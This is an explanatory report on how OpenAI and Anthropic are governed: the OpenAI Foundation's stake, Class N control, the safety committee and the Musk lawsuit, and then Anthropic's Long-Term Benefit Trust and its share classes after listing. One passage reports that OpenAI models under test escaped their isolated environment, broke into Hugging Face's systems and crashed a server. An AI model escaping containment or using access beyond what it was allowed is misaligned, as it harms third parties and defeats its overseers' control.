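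OpenAI writes that the shares and the warrant together position the Foundation to be "the single largest long-term beneficiary" of its success. Even a small warrant could put the Foundation in first place, because it started only about one percentage point behind Microsoft.

The tax filing gives a better clue to the warrant's size, if the $26.8 billion of share rights is the warrant's value, as seems likely. Such rights are usually priced with the Black–Scholes formula, which depends heavily on volatility, a measure of how widely the share price swings in a year. With volatility of 50 percent and an interest rate of 4.5 percent, the right to buy a share in 15 years at ten times today's price is worth about 37 percent of today's share price, so $26.8 billion would correspond to a warrant covering about 13 percent of the company. The warrant would cover about 23 percent with volatility of 40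 percent, and about 8 percent with volatility of 70 percent. OpenAI has not published the assumptions behind its figure, so this is only a rough range.

More detail may come out if OpenAI goes public, since a prospectus would normally describe any large warrant. By June 2026 the company had filed confidentially for an offering, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*.

### Why the residual claim was hard to price

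Shortly before the deal closed, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz argued that a sale at fair market value would have left the nonprofit with more than half of the company. In Transformer's summary of his argument, the nonprofit was selling its claim on the outcome in which AGI goes well and OpenAI is worth trillions, and Mowshowitz wrote that "they shouldn't sell it cheap."

Whether 26 percent was cheap depends mostly on how likely that outcome was. Tern, the imaginary company with the ten-times cap, shows how much. The charity's residual claim is worth nothing in the modest outcome, when Tern pays out $60 million, and $900 million in the extraordinary one, when it pays out $1 billion. Suppose the investors offer to swap that claim for ordinary shares. The fair percentage is the one that gives the charity the same amount on average:

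| Chance of the extraordinary outcome | Average value of the residual claim | Average payout by the whole company | Fair percentage for the charity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | $9 million | $69.4 million | 13 percent |
| 2.5 percent | $22.5 million | $83.5 million | 27 percent |
| 5 percent | $45 million | $107 million | 42 percent |
| 10 percent | $90 million | $154 million | 58 percent |

At Tern, a 26 percent stake is fair if the chance of the extraordinary outcome is about 2.4 percent, and a 50 percent stake is fair if the chance is about 7 percent. Nobody can measure such a small probability well enough to tell 2 percent from 7. These probabilities would be different for OpenAI, because its caps and possible payouts are different, but its nonprofit had the same problem because almost all the value of the nonprofit's claim came from an outcome with no precedent.

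Share prices were little help in valuing the residual claim. Buyers in OpenAI's 2025 funding rounds were paying for claims they expected to become ordinary shares, and nobody had ever traded the residual claim by itself.

The average payout may also be the wrong measure of the claim's value. An ordinary investor would pay less than $45 million for a 5 percent chance of $900 million, because the most likely result is nothing. A charity that acts for all of humanity might reasonably value the claim at more than its average, because many people might depend on the nonprofit's money if AI does concentrate wealth in a few hands. But a dollar spent on safety research before then could do more good than many dollars afterwards.

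### OpenAI's case for the exchange

OpenAI relies on this last argument. Taylor (2025) announced the completed deal in *Built to benefit everyone*, writing that the nonprofit "now has a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives". Under the old terms, the nonprofit would have received very little until the other holders had reached their caps. It can now sell shares long before OpenAI makes a profit. The nonprofit has made little use of its wealth so far, awarding about $41 million in grants in 2025, but it held the shares for only the last two months of that year and has since announced far larger plans.

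The second argument is that the nonprofit could gain by accepting a smaller part of a company that can attract more capital, because a claim on the profits of a company that falls behind its rivals may be worth nothing. By Tern's figures, with a 3 percent chance of the extraordinary outcome, the residual claim is worth $27 million on average and a 26 percent stake only $22.9 million. But if the swap attracts enough investment to raise the chance to 5 percent, the stake is worth $27.8 million, slightly more than the residual claim was worth at 3 percent.

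This explains why OpenAI wanted to sell ordinary shares to new investors, but not fully why it released the old investors from their caps. Microsoft and the first-round investors had accepted those caps when they invested between 2019 and 2023, and OpenAI could in principle have kept them and issued ordinary shares only to newcomers. That would have made its structure more complicated, and complexity was one of the things investors disliked. OpenAI also wanted Microsoft to give up some contractual rights, which Microsoft was unlikely to do for nothing.

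The nonprofit's residual claim was also shrinking before the exchange, because of the 20 percent yearly increases in Microsoft's cap agreed in 2023. After ten increases, the cap would have risen from $92 billion to about $570 billion, and OpenAI would have had to pay all of that before the nonprofit collected on its claim. This suggests that the nonprofit gave up less in 2025 than the original 100-times cap implies. But it does little to answer critics, because the nonprofit had already lost part of its claim in 2023.

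OpenAI's own expectations are a reason not to put a low price on the residual claim. Altman assumed in his original case for the cap that profits could be enormous, and Taylor assumes in his argument that AGI will arrive. A board that believes this should place a high value on a claim to the profits of a company that builds AGI. The board could reply that even if the technology works, several companies might sell similar systems at low prices, which would hold those profits down. That is a serious possibility and would make the residual claim worth much less. OpenAI has not said what odds it assumed.

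### Who checked the price

OpenAI says that independent financial advisers assisted the nonprofit's board and that the directors approved the terms unanimously. Those directors were responsible for both the charity that was giving up its claim and the business that needed investors. Their dual role makes an outside check more important, though it does not show that they neglected the charity.

Delaware had the means to value the nonprofit's residual claim. The Delaware Department of Justice lists fair financial treatment of the nonprofit among the three aims of its review, and Moelis had the expertise to assess it. But none of the eight commitments in the department's announcement concerns the size of the stake or the warrant. The announcement also does not give a valuation of the residual claim or mention whether the review changed the percentage.

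The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) makes Bonta's decision not to object conditional on several statements by OpenAI, including that the deal was "fair or reasonable from a financial point of view" to the nonprofit. Bonta's office writes there that it is "expressly and solely relying" on information and statements from OpenAI. Bonta told Fortune that his office had conducted a "robust investigation" and secured concessions to ensure that charitable assets went to their intended purpose. The office may well have tested the figures, but the memorandum does not record any valuation by the office itself.

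The critics' best point is that neither OpenAI nor the attorneys general have published an independent valuation. A valuation would not have settled the matter, since it would have relied on guesses about the same tiny probabilities that everyone else has to guess, but outsiders could at least have examined and disputed those guesses.

The only outside offer came in February 2025, when Musk's lawyer sent OpenAI a proposal to buy all the nonprofit's assets for about $97.4 billion (Toberoff (2025), in *Letter of Intent*). The recapitalization eight months later looks like a better deal for the nonprofit, which obtained shares worth $130 billion and kept control of OpenAI, partly because OpenAI's value had risen a great deal in between. Musk's group had offered 62 percent of the $157 billion at which investors valued OpenAI in October 2024, while the nonprofit ended up with 26 percent of $500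 billion. Musk was a competitor and was already suing OpenAI, so the bid may not have reflected what a neutral buyer would have paid.

### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk's lawsuit could have reversed the exchange. Musk had given OpenAI about $38 million in its early years. He sued in 2024, alleging that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had broken a promise to keep it a nonprofit and had unjustly enriched themselves. *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Musk asked the court to direct $150 billion in damages to a charitable trust and to unwind the for-profit structure.

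Musk sued as a private person. In April 2025, California's attorney general refused to make him a relator, someone who sues on the state's behalf. OpenAI informed the court of the refusal in its *Statement of Recent Decision* (2025).

After three weeks of testimony, the jury took less than two hours on 18 May 2026 to find unanimously that Musk had sued too late. The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it and dismissed the claims, including one that Microsoft had assisted in the alleged breach. Finet explains in *Jury Finds Elon Musk Waited Too Long to Sue OpenAI* that Musk had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust and two years for unjust enrichment. Musk claimed he discovered the broken promise in 2022, but the jury agreed with OpenAI, which produced evidence that he knew about the change by 2021.

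The jurors stopped at the first question on the verdict form, according to the Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). They found that Musk, a donor to OpenAI, had waited too long to sue, based on what he knew several years before the recapitalization. They did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose or whether 26 percent was a fair price. OpenAI therefore kept its new structure, and no court has ruled on whether the exchange was fair to the nonprofit.

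Musk said he would appeal, complaining that the case had been decided on a "calendar technicality". Gonzalez Rogers suggested that an appeal would be hard to win, because the date by which Musk should have sued was a question of fact and the jury had substantial evidence for its answer.

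## What the OpenAI Foundation controls

The OpenAI Foundation owns 26 percent of OpenAI Group but chooses all its directors, which a shareholder with that stake could not normally do. It has this power because, besides its ordinary shares, it holds a special security called Class N common stock. (Anthropic's Class N shares, which have no vote, are unrelated.) The Foundation's wealth comes from its ordinary shares, which it could sell without losing control.

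### Class N stock

OpenAI set out the Foundation's main rights in its agreement with the California Department of Justice (2025). As long as the Foundation holds Class N stock, its board alone appoints OpenAI Group's directors, and it can also remove them. OpenAI Group needs the Foundation's written approval to sell itself or its main assets, change its mission, amend its governance guidelines or issue more Class N stock. It also needs approval to create other shares that vote in the election of directors, because those shares could let someone else choose the directors. Class B shares, which OpenAI Group may issue to buy another business, are an exception, and the agreement does not specify what votes they carry.

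Other shareholders can also remove directors. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) reports that OpenAI Group's charter allows removal by a two-thirds vote of shareholders, but the other shareholders cannot remove more than a third of the board, or three of its nine directors, in any twelve months. The Foundation would appoint the replacements, so shareholders could remove a director who was costing them money but could not choose the successor.

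The Foundation's ordinary shares help protect its directors against a shareholder vote to remove them. If the Foundation voted its 26 percent against a removal, the other side would need about 90 percent of the remaining shares, which it could not reach without Microsoft. If the Foundation sold its ordinary shares, the other side would need only two-thirds. The Foundation could sell its whole stake and still control the board, as Catherine Bracy and Orson Aguilar point out in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* (2026), but shareholders would then find it easier to remove the directors it chose.

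Only the Foundation's board can give up the Class N stock. The Foundation must give California's attorney general 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a new mission for the company or any material cut in Class N's rights. The agreement does not give the attorney general a veto, but the notice period allows enough time to go to court.

### When directors must ignore profits

As directors of a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group's board members ordinarily balance shareholders' financial interests against the mission and the interests of people the company affects. The attorneys general of Delaware and California insisted on an exception for safety and security issues, on which the directors must consider only the mission and "may not consider the pecuniary interests of stockholders or ...".

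| Decision | Who decides | Do shareholders' profits count? |
|---|---|---|
| Appointing a company director | The Foundation's board | No, its duties are to the mission and the public |
| Halting the release of a dangerous model | The Foundation's safety committee or the company's board | No |
| Setting the price of ChatGPT | The company's board and managers | Yes, alongside the mission and the people affected |
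| Selling the company | The company's board and shareholders, with the Foundation's written approval | Yes for the company, no for the Foundation |

If each week of delay in releasing a new model would cost OpenAI $200 million in sales, the directors must ignore that loss when deciding whether the model is safe to release, but they can consider it when setting prices. Other decisions are harder to classify, such as how many engineers should monitor models during testing. Not For Private Gain, a coalition that opposed the restructuring, regretted that the rule does not explicitly cover lobbying, where the company's commercial interests could also conflict with its mission. OpenAI has not published its interpretation of "safety and security".

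Directors can also still consider commercial concerns as part of the mission, which is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. A director might sincerely believe that a delay would let a less careful competitor take the lead, or that lost revenue would leave less money for safety research. The rule permits both arguments, and an outsider would struggle to tell them apart from concern about the share price.

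The Foundation exercises its authority over safety mainly through its Safety and Security Committee. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer. According to the Delaware Department of Justice, the committee can order changes to a model or halt its release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. OpenAI also promised California a contract that would give the committee an effective right of approval over the company's actions on safety, but it has not published the contract.

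Kolter testified in the Musk trial that the committee had twice formally asked OpenAI to delay models, and that its requests for more information had delayed others. He reported no pushback. This is the best public evidence that the committee uses its powers, although OpenAI has not disclosed the reasons for the delays or how long they lasted.

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their isolated environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Not For Private Gain (2026) describes several missed warnings. On 27 June, OpenAI staff linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that stopping it "was not required". On 4 July, the models crashed an internal server, and three days later OpenAI resumed testing their hacking abilities. The coalition therefore considers OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with the rule that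 only the mission counts.

OpenAI misjudged a danger in this incident, but that does not show that any director put profits first. It is not publicly known whether anyone told the committee about the earlier warnings, which matters because the committee cannot halt something it has not heard about. Its members are part-time directors, and as of September 2026 Not For Private Gain had found no public evidence that the Foundation employed anyone to help them oversee the company.

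Under the California agreement, OpenAI Group must give the Foundation reasonable access to its staff, research and AI models free of charge. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. OpenAI Group must also publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year, and its senior managers must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter.

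### Nine directors on both boards

The Foundation has 11 directors, and nine of them also sit on the board of OpenAI Group. The other two are Kolter and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher whose appointment the Foundation announced on 9 September 2026. Until then, Kolter had been the only Foundation director who was not on the Group's board.

Delaware gave the Foundation a year from the recapitalization to have at least two directors who do not sit on the company's board. The appointment of Christiano, a newcomer, met that condition about seven weeks before the deadline, without anyone giving up a seat on the company's board. OpenAI had described a different way of meeting it, in which an existing director would leave that board. California's version of the condition also refers to a "current" director, which could mean someone already serving in October 2025.

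Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and later worked on testing advanced models for the US government. Christiano (2026) wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level, so he does not seem to have joined the board as a loyal supporter. He also sits on the safety committee, where his vote probably counts for more than on the full board.

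On the full board, he and Kolter have two votes out of 11. If a simple majority is enough to replace a company director, they would need four more votes, all from members of the board they were trying to change. By Not For Private Gain's count, six of the other nine directors also have commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, runs a company that builds chatbots with OpenAI's models. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July 2026, run the banks Nubank and BNY, both OpenAI customers. Customers would probably not want OpenAI to halt a product they rely on, though they do not necessarily want its shares to rise and might even prefer lower prices. The company's board decides which of its own directors count as independent.

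OpenAI says the overlap between the two boards avoids "fragmented governance". Separate boards might spend their time fighting, and a Foundation board that knew little about the business would be easy to mislead. But Kolter and Christiano can attend the company's board meetings without voting, so the Foundation could keep its directors informed with much less overlap. The nine shared directors must attend annual training on their duties to each board. This might clear up confusion about those duties, but it would do little for a director with divided loyalties.

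In November 2023, the nonprofit's board dismissed OpenAI's chief executive. Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen therefore went a little too far when he told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because nothing showed that it had ever made the business follow its values.

### The dismissal of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023, four of the nonprofit's six directors removed Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with the board. The other two directors were Altman and Greg Brockman, who lost his position as chair and resigned from the company the same day.

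The directors had the legal power to fire Altman. The nonprofit controlled the partnership that ran the business, and it had no shareholders who could vote its directors out. Microsoft had committed $13 billion but had no board seat and no vote. Altman held no special shares of the kind that protect many founders. Some investors considered suing, according to Reuters, but they had invested on terms that put the mission ahead of their profits.

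The employees had no vote either, but by the following Monday more than 700 of about 770 had signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the directors resigned and Altman returned. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, signed it too, although he had voted to dismiss Altman three days earlier.

Microsoft made that threat believable. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, offered Altman and Brockman a new research group, and its chief technology officer publicly promised OpenAI's staff jobs that matched their pay. Microsoft also supplied OpenAI's computing power and had a licence to its existing technology, so the staff could have resumed much of their work there. Without that offer, they would have had to split up among competitors or start over.

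The employees also had a lot of money at stake. The investment firm Thrive Capital was about to lead a purchase of their profit participation units, which was their only practical way to turn the units into cash. An employee with $2 million of units stood to lose most of that if the company collapsed. The sale would probably go ahead if Altman came back, and Microsoft might compensate employees for their units if everyone left to work there.

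Signing the letter was therefore the safer financial choice for most employees, and it became safer as more colleagues signed, because nobody wanted to be left holding units in an empty company. No one can know how much of the revolt was about money. Many employees admired Altman, and the directors explained so little that even those who worried about safety had few reasons to side with the board.

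Altman was chief executive again within five days. Sutskever, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, three of the four directors who had dismissed him, left the board. The fourth, Adam D'Angelo, stayed and is still a director. Taylor joined as chair. The sale of employees' units went ahead early in 2024.

The directors gave way because holding out would have left them in legal control of a company with almost no staff. No court or shareholder vote overruled them. The attorneys general did nothing in 2025 to prevent a repeat, and doing so would have been hard because they cannot forbid engineers to resign. The employees' ordinary shares are now worth far more than their units were in 2023, so a similar dispute would put more of their money at risk.

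The safety committee may be in a better position than the board was in 2023, because it can delay a single model without dismissing anyone. A delay of a few weeks is unlikely to provoke a mass resignation, but a long halt to OpenAI's main product just before a large share sale might provoke one.

### Novo Nordisk

Foundations have controlled large companies for decades, particularly in Denmark. The Novo Nordisk Foundation owns about 28 percent of the drugmaker Novo Nordisk but has about three-quarters of the votes. It has these votes through a holding company with high-vote shares, which the foundation's statutes forbid it to sell. In October 2025, after a steep fall in the share price, the foundation and the company's board disagreed about how quickly to replace directors. The chair and six other directors stepped down, and the foundation's chair took over as the company's chair the following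 month.

The Novo Nordisk Foundation prevailed, while OpenAI's nonprofit did not in 2023. Much of the difference is probably due to what the two companies own. Novo Nordisk keeps its patents and factories when employees leave, and no competitor was offering to hire its whole workforce. But the foundation was trying to improve the company's commercial performance, which most other shareholders also wanted. Its success is therefore weak evidence about what would happen if a foundation ordered a company to give up profits.

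The Danish foundation also receives regular dividends, so it can make grants without selling its stake. OpenAI still loses money, so its Foundation needs another source of cash.

### What the Foundation has spent

In 2025, the Foundation gave about $41 million to more than 200 organizations, an average of about $200,000 each, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). When the recapitalization closed in October, OpenAI announced a $25 billion commitment to health and to AI resilience, meaning technical work to reduce the risks of AI. It set no date for spending the money.

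In March 2026, the Foundation announced its first full-time hires and a plan to spend at least $1 billion over the next year. By December it had approved $1 billion of grants in eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese news report that draws on the New York Times. At that rate of approval, it would take nearly 17 years to commit the full $25 billion.

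The OpenAI Foundation is making grants at a rate of about $1.5 billion a year, or 0.9 percent of its $167 billion in holdings. American law requires private foundations to spend roughly 5 percent of their assets each year. The OpenAI Foundation is not in that category, but if the rule applied, it would have to spend more than $8 billion a year. Some of the delay is understandable, because the Foundation had little money until October 2025, and a charity that rushed to spend $8 billion would probably waste much of it. The Foundation has since hired experienced people, including Jacob Trefethen, a health and science grantmaker, and OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba, who leads the work on AI resilience.

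The slow start is harder to reconcile with OpenAI's argument for the exchange, that the nonprofit would have major resources before AGI arrived. Not For Private Gain notes that Altman expected OpenAI to have, by the end of 2026, an internal system he would call AGI. If he is roughly right, most of the Foundation's money will arrive after the period when OpenAI argued it would be most useful.

The OpenAI Foundation has three main programs, covering life sciences, AI resilience and civil society. Its projects in September 2026 included public health data and AI forecasting for small farmers. These are ordinary charitable causes, but some of its other spending is closer to OpenAI's business. In June, the Foundation became a founding partner of RAISE US, which helps American workers adapt to AI. Amazon, Microsoft and Anthropic appeared to pay their shares from company funds, and Not For Private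 Gain asks why OpenAI's share came from the Foundation.

The coalition raises a similar concern about a much larger sum, the 5 percent of shares that OpenAI has reportedly proposed each AI company give the US government. OpenAI has not made clear whether it would issue new shares or use existing ones, which could include the Foundation's. New shares would dilute every owner of OpenAI equally. If all the shares came from the Foundation, it would lose almost a fifth of its stake and the other shareholders would lose nothing.

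### The stock market listing

OpenAI filed confidentially for a stock market listing in June 2026. Business Today's *OpenAI files for IPO, says AI should not concentrate power* (2026) reports that Altman published a post at the same time, arguing that AI should be widely distributed and not controlled by a few companies or governments. The latest public plan is to list in 2027, according to Garfinkle's September report, *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027* (2026).

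There are two explanations for the delay of OpenAI's IPO. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn*, reported at the end of June that Altman was holding out for a valuation of $1 trillion. In September, Altman called it an "ill-advised moment" to go public because OpenAI still had work to do on safety and alignment (Ma (2026), in *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). Both explanations may be true. The report about the valuation came out before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, so safety may have become a stronger reason over the summer. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months earlier, and that the quarter was running nearly 20 percent below the company's own projections.

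A listing would make it much easier for the Foundation to sell shares and pay for grants. It should not affect the Class N rights, because the company cannot weaken them without the Foundation's consent. But the Foundation's board could agree to changes as part of the listing, and Not For Private Gain asks OpenAI to confirm that both Class N and the safety committee's contract will survive. Employees would also be able to sell their shares on any trading day after an initial waiting period, so a crisis like the one in 2023 would affect the share price within minutes rather than threaten a single large payout.

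EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 50 nonprofit, labor and philanthropic organizations, has asked the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock market regulator, to make OpenAI fully disclose the risks of its governance and what they could cost investors. Bracy and Aguilar, who belong to the coalition, want the SEC to pause OpenAI's listing or attach conditions to it until the company does so. They are worried because the SEC has proposed requiring less disclosure from companies that list at high valuations.

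The coalition's groups want the charity to be strong, so it is odd that they present the Foundation's control as a danger to shareholders. But clear disclosure would also help the Foundation. Investors who read before buying shares that directors must ignore profits on safety issues would have less reason to complain when the directors did so. Anthropic described its trustees' powers in its prospectus and still sold its shares above the expected price range.

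Bracy and Aguilar also write that the California attorney general's office, responding to their request for public records, told them it was investigating OpenAI. The office has not necessarily found any wrongdoing, since public agencies often mention an open investigation when they decline to release documents. But Attorney General Rob Bonta's decision not to object to the recapitalization was conditional on the accuracy of what OpenAI had told him, so finding a serious misstatement could reopen the deal.

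## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of the company's seven directors, but it does not limit any investor's return. The trustees cannot cap dividends, buybacks or the price at which shareholders sell. They can affect returns only through the directors they elect.

Anthropic's Trust holds a single Class T share, which gives it votes but no claim on the company's money, and its trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic. The OpenAI Foundation, by contrast, chooses OpenAI's directors and also owns about a quarter of the company, so it gains when the shares rise.

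### The design of 2023

Anthropic wrote an early version of the Trust, called the Long-Term Benefit Committee, into the documents for its Series A fundraising round in 2021. The committee was not due to elect a director until 2023. When it announced the Trust that year, Anthropic said it had used the time to improve the legal structure and look for trustees.

Anthropic wanted the trust because it thought AI could have enormous externalities, meaning costs and benefits for people who have no dealings with the business responsible. For example, the victim of a cyberattack carried out with Anthropic's models can't negotiate with the company as a customer or supplier can. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic already allowed its directors to consider such people. But only shareholders could elect, remove or sue directors, so directors faced little risk if they ignored the public. Anthropic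 therefore created what it called "a different kind of stockholder", one with votes but no interest in profit.

Anthropic's trust is a purpose trust, a form allowed by Delaware law in which trustees pursue a stated purpose. In an ordinary trust, they manage property for particular people, who can sue if the trustees neglect them. Anthropic's trustees must use their powers to ensure that the company balances shareholders' financial interests with its mission and the interests of people it affects. They therefore have to give profits some weight, whereas OpenAI's directors must ignore profits when they make decisions about safety and security.

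The Trust has five seats, and trustees serve one-year terms. Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees, who have chosen their own successors since then. Morley and colleagues write that the trustees must consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive about appointments. According to Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026), the trustees decide by majority vote, can renew their terms without limit, and must give advance notice to the board's nominating committee. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and a co-founder, sits on that committee. Management can therefore comment on a prospective trustee, but these rules do not give it a veto.

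The Trust gained its power over the board in stages. Under the 2023 plan, it would elect one of five directors, then two, then three, as time passed or Anthropic raised more money. Anthropic promised that the Trust would elect a majority within four years. It chose stages because it wanted a chance to correct mistakes in an untested structure and believed that a young company often works best with simple governance. The board later grew to seven seats, and the Trust has had the right to fill four of them since February 2026.

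The trustees also receive advance notice of some major actions. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), gives two examples: transferring a sufficiently capable AI model and transferring a majority of the company's shares. The trustees can ask Anthropic for information and resources, though the company may refuse in order to protect confidential customer information or avoid a clearly unreasonable expense.

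If the trustees believed that Anthropic was about to release a dangerous model, they generally could not order the company to stop, because they have no authority over strategy or daily management, as *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out. They could advise the board to delay the release. If the directors they had elected disagreed, the trustees could remove them and elect others, who could vote for a delay or replace the chief executive. This might take days or weeks unless the trustees already had willing candidates. The new directors would also have to balance the danger against shareholders' interests, because they would owe their duties to the company, not the Trust.

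### Who votes on what since the listing

The Trust kept its four seats when Anthropic listed in November 2026, but the co-founders gained a new source of power. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the first public version of its prospectus, shows how the votes are divided.

| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | The Trust | Electing and removing a majority of the directors, currently four of seven | No |
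| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1 percent of the general vote, which elects the other three directors | No |
| A | Public investors, the co-founders and others | The remaining 49.9 percent of the general vote | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | A few limited matters | No |

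The founders' 50.1 percent of the shareholder vote does not count in the election of the Trust's four directors, and the Trust has no vote on matters that go to shareholders generally. A sale of the company would ordinarily need the support of both the Trust's directors and the founders, because under Delaware law the board has to approve a merger before shareholders vote on it. The Trust's directors could refuse to put a sale to a vote, and the founders could vote down a sale that the board supported.

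One of the four board seats that the Trust fills requires additional approval. Whoever gives that approval could keep the seat empty by refusing every candidate. The board would then have three directors elected by the Trust and three by the general vote, so the Trust would no longer have a majority.

The seven co-founders also own about 240 million Class A shares each, or about 1.7 billion in all, which gives them some of the other 49.9 percent. They could sell or give away nearly all of those shares without losing their majority. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that the extra voting power was meant to help protect Anthropic's leaders from outside shareholder pressure, and that they had not had it before.

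Founder control of this kind is common among technology companies. Lichtenberg cites the finance professor Jay Ritter's finding that 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Anthropic is more unusual in that the founders' majority elects only a minority of the board.

The founders can direct the Class F share's votes only if most of them agree on how to vote it. Otherwise, its votes split in the same proportion as the Class A votes. For example, if Class A holders voted 60 to 40 in favor of a proposal, the Class F votes would split the same way, and the proposal would pass with 60 percent. The public's votes would decide the result, along with those the founders cast with their own Class A shares.

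According to Zinner, Amazon and Google owned 14.6 percent and 13.4 percent of Anthropic after the offering. They have no general vote, but their contracts with the company give them another kind of influence. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets. Anthropic also had about $70.7 billion of contractual commitments due in the twelve months after September 2026. Directors who delayed an important model could therefore make it harder to pay for computing power. The roughly $117 billion that Anthropic kept from its share sales reduces this risk for now, but future directors may not have such a large reserve.

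### After the founders leave

The Class F share lapses after 90 days in which fewer than three of the seven co-founders remain in the company that holds it. The Class A holders would then elect three directors, with one vote per share. The Trust would still elect the other four, because its Class T share has no expiry date. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) expects the Trust to run Anthropic from that point.

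When the founders' share lapses, the board will also divide into three groups of similar size, each serving three-year terms. Many companies once used this arrangement to discourage hostile takeovers, because a buyer could replace only about a third of the board each year. At Anthropic, a buyer would also be limited by the general vote, which elects only three directors.

Rijo found that two charities that own Anthropic stock have given Dario Amodei, the chief executive, irrevocable rights to vote their shares. Those votes make little difference while the founders' share has a majority. They could matter when the founders are deadlocked, and more so if he still has the rights after the founders' share lapses.

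Anthropic has also planned for the possibility that the Trust loses its Class T share. KSL reports that directors would still have to follow the rules on the company's public benefit purpose, even if the new holder was not bound by the mission. But those rules require only that directors balance the mission against other interests, and the trustees could no longer dismiss directors for striking the wrong balance.

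### Who can overrule the trustees

The Trust's designers did not intend every detail of it to be permanent. Morley and colleagues describe three ways to make major changes. First, the trustees could agree on a change with the shareholders. Second, they could agree on one with Anthropic's directors, but only until the Trust gained the right to elect most of the directors, after which the trustees could in effect have been negotiating with people they had chosen. Third, a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the Trust or its powers against the trustees' wishes.

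Anthropic called this last option a "failsafe". It included the option because it thought that companies rarely get something so new right at the first attempt, and that shareholders needed protection if the trustees used their powers badly. A body that chooses its own members can drift far from its purpose, and no beneficiary can sue it. The override was also meant to become harder to use, requiring a larger supermajority as the Trust gained power and the technology became more dangerous.

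These are good reasons to allow some kind of override. But shareholders have the strongest financial reason to remove a limit on their own power, so the protection depended on the size of the supermajority and whose votes counted. Anthropic did not give those details in its 2023 announcement.

An entry on the reference site Longterm Wiki puts the threshold at 75 percent of the voting power until November 2025. According to an automated check of the entry, this was one of two routes, and the other involved majorities of the founders' stock and of the preferred stock held by investors. The 75 percent did not include non-voting preferred stock or the Trust's own shares. If these details are right, an investor with non-voting stock could not have helped to reach the threshold, however much it had invested.

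By September 2026, the company's charter no longer had an override. Loops found a procedure for converting the Class T share into ordinary stock, but it required the Trust's consent and supermajorities of several other share classes. Loops presumed that the trust agreement, which was still secret, still contained some way to dissolve the Trust.

The structure adopted for the listing provides a different way to overrule the Trust. Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees can do so together. A month before the filing, Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) reported that the employees' special stock would act as a tie-breaker on some corporate issues. This Class E stock gives employees votes but pays them nothing, and they lose it if they go to work for a competitor.

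Outside investors are in a weaker position than in 2023, because they cannot form a majority of the general vote without the founders, let alone a supermajority. This makes the Trust much better protected against investors who would demand higher profits at the expense of safety. Its protection is still weak if Anthropic's own leaders and staff want to move too fast, because they have the power to override it.

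OpenAI's 2023 crisis was a dispute of that second kind. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) notes that Anthropic listed in the week of the third anniversary of Sam Altman's dismissal. OpenAI's staff reversed the dismissal by threatening to resign, but at Anthropic an alliance of founders and staff could overrule the trustees by voting. A vote might be less destructive than a threat of mass resignation, but it would also make it easier to defeat trustees who were right about a danger their colleagues preferred to ignore.

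The founders cannot overrule the Trust by themselves, so the employees' votes are still a check on them. Some employees joined Anthropic because of its safety mission and might refuse to help the founders overrule the Trust. But employees who own valuable ordinary shares would have the same conflict of interest as OpenAI's staff did in 2023, particularly if the trustees wanted to halt a major product.

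### The argument that the Trust is powerless

The best-known criticism of the Trust, the online essay *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, argued mainly that shareholders could apparently change or abolish the Trust, and that nobody outside the company could tell how hard this would be. If a few large investors held enough votes, they might never need to use this power, because the trustees would know they had it. The essay established that Anthropic had not publicly shown that the Trust could act against shareholders' wishes, but not that the Trust was powerless.

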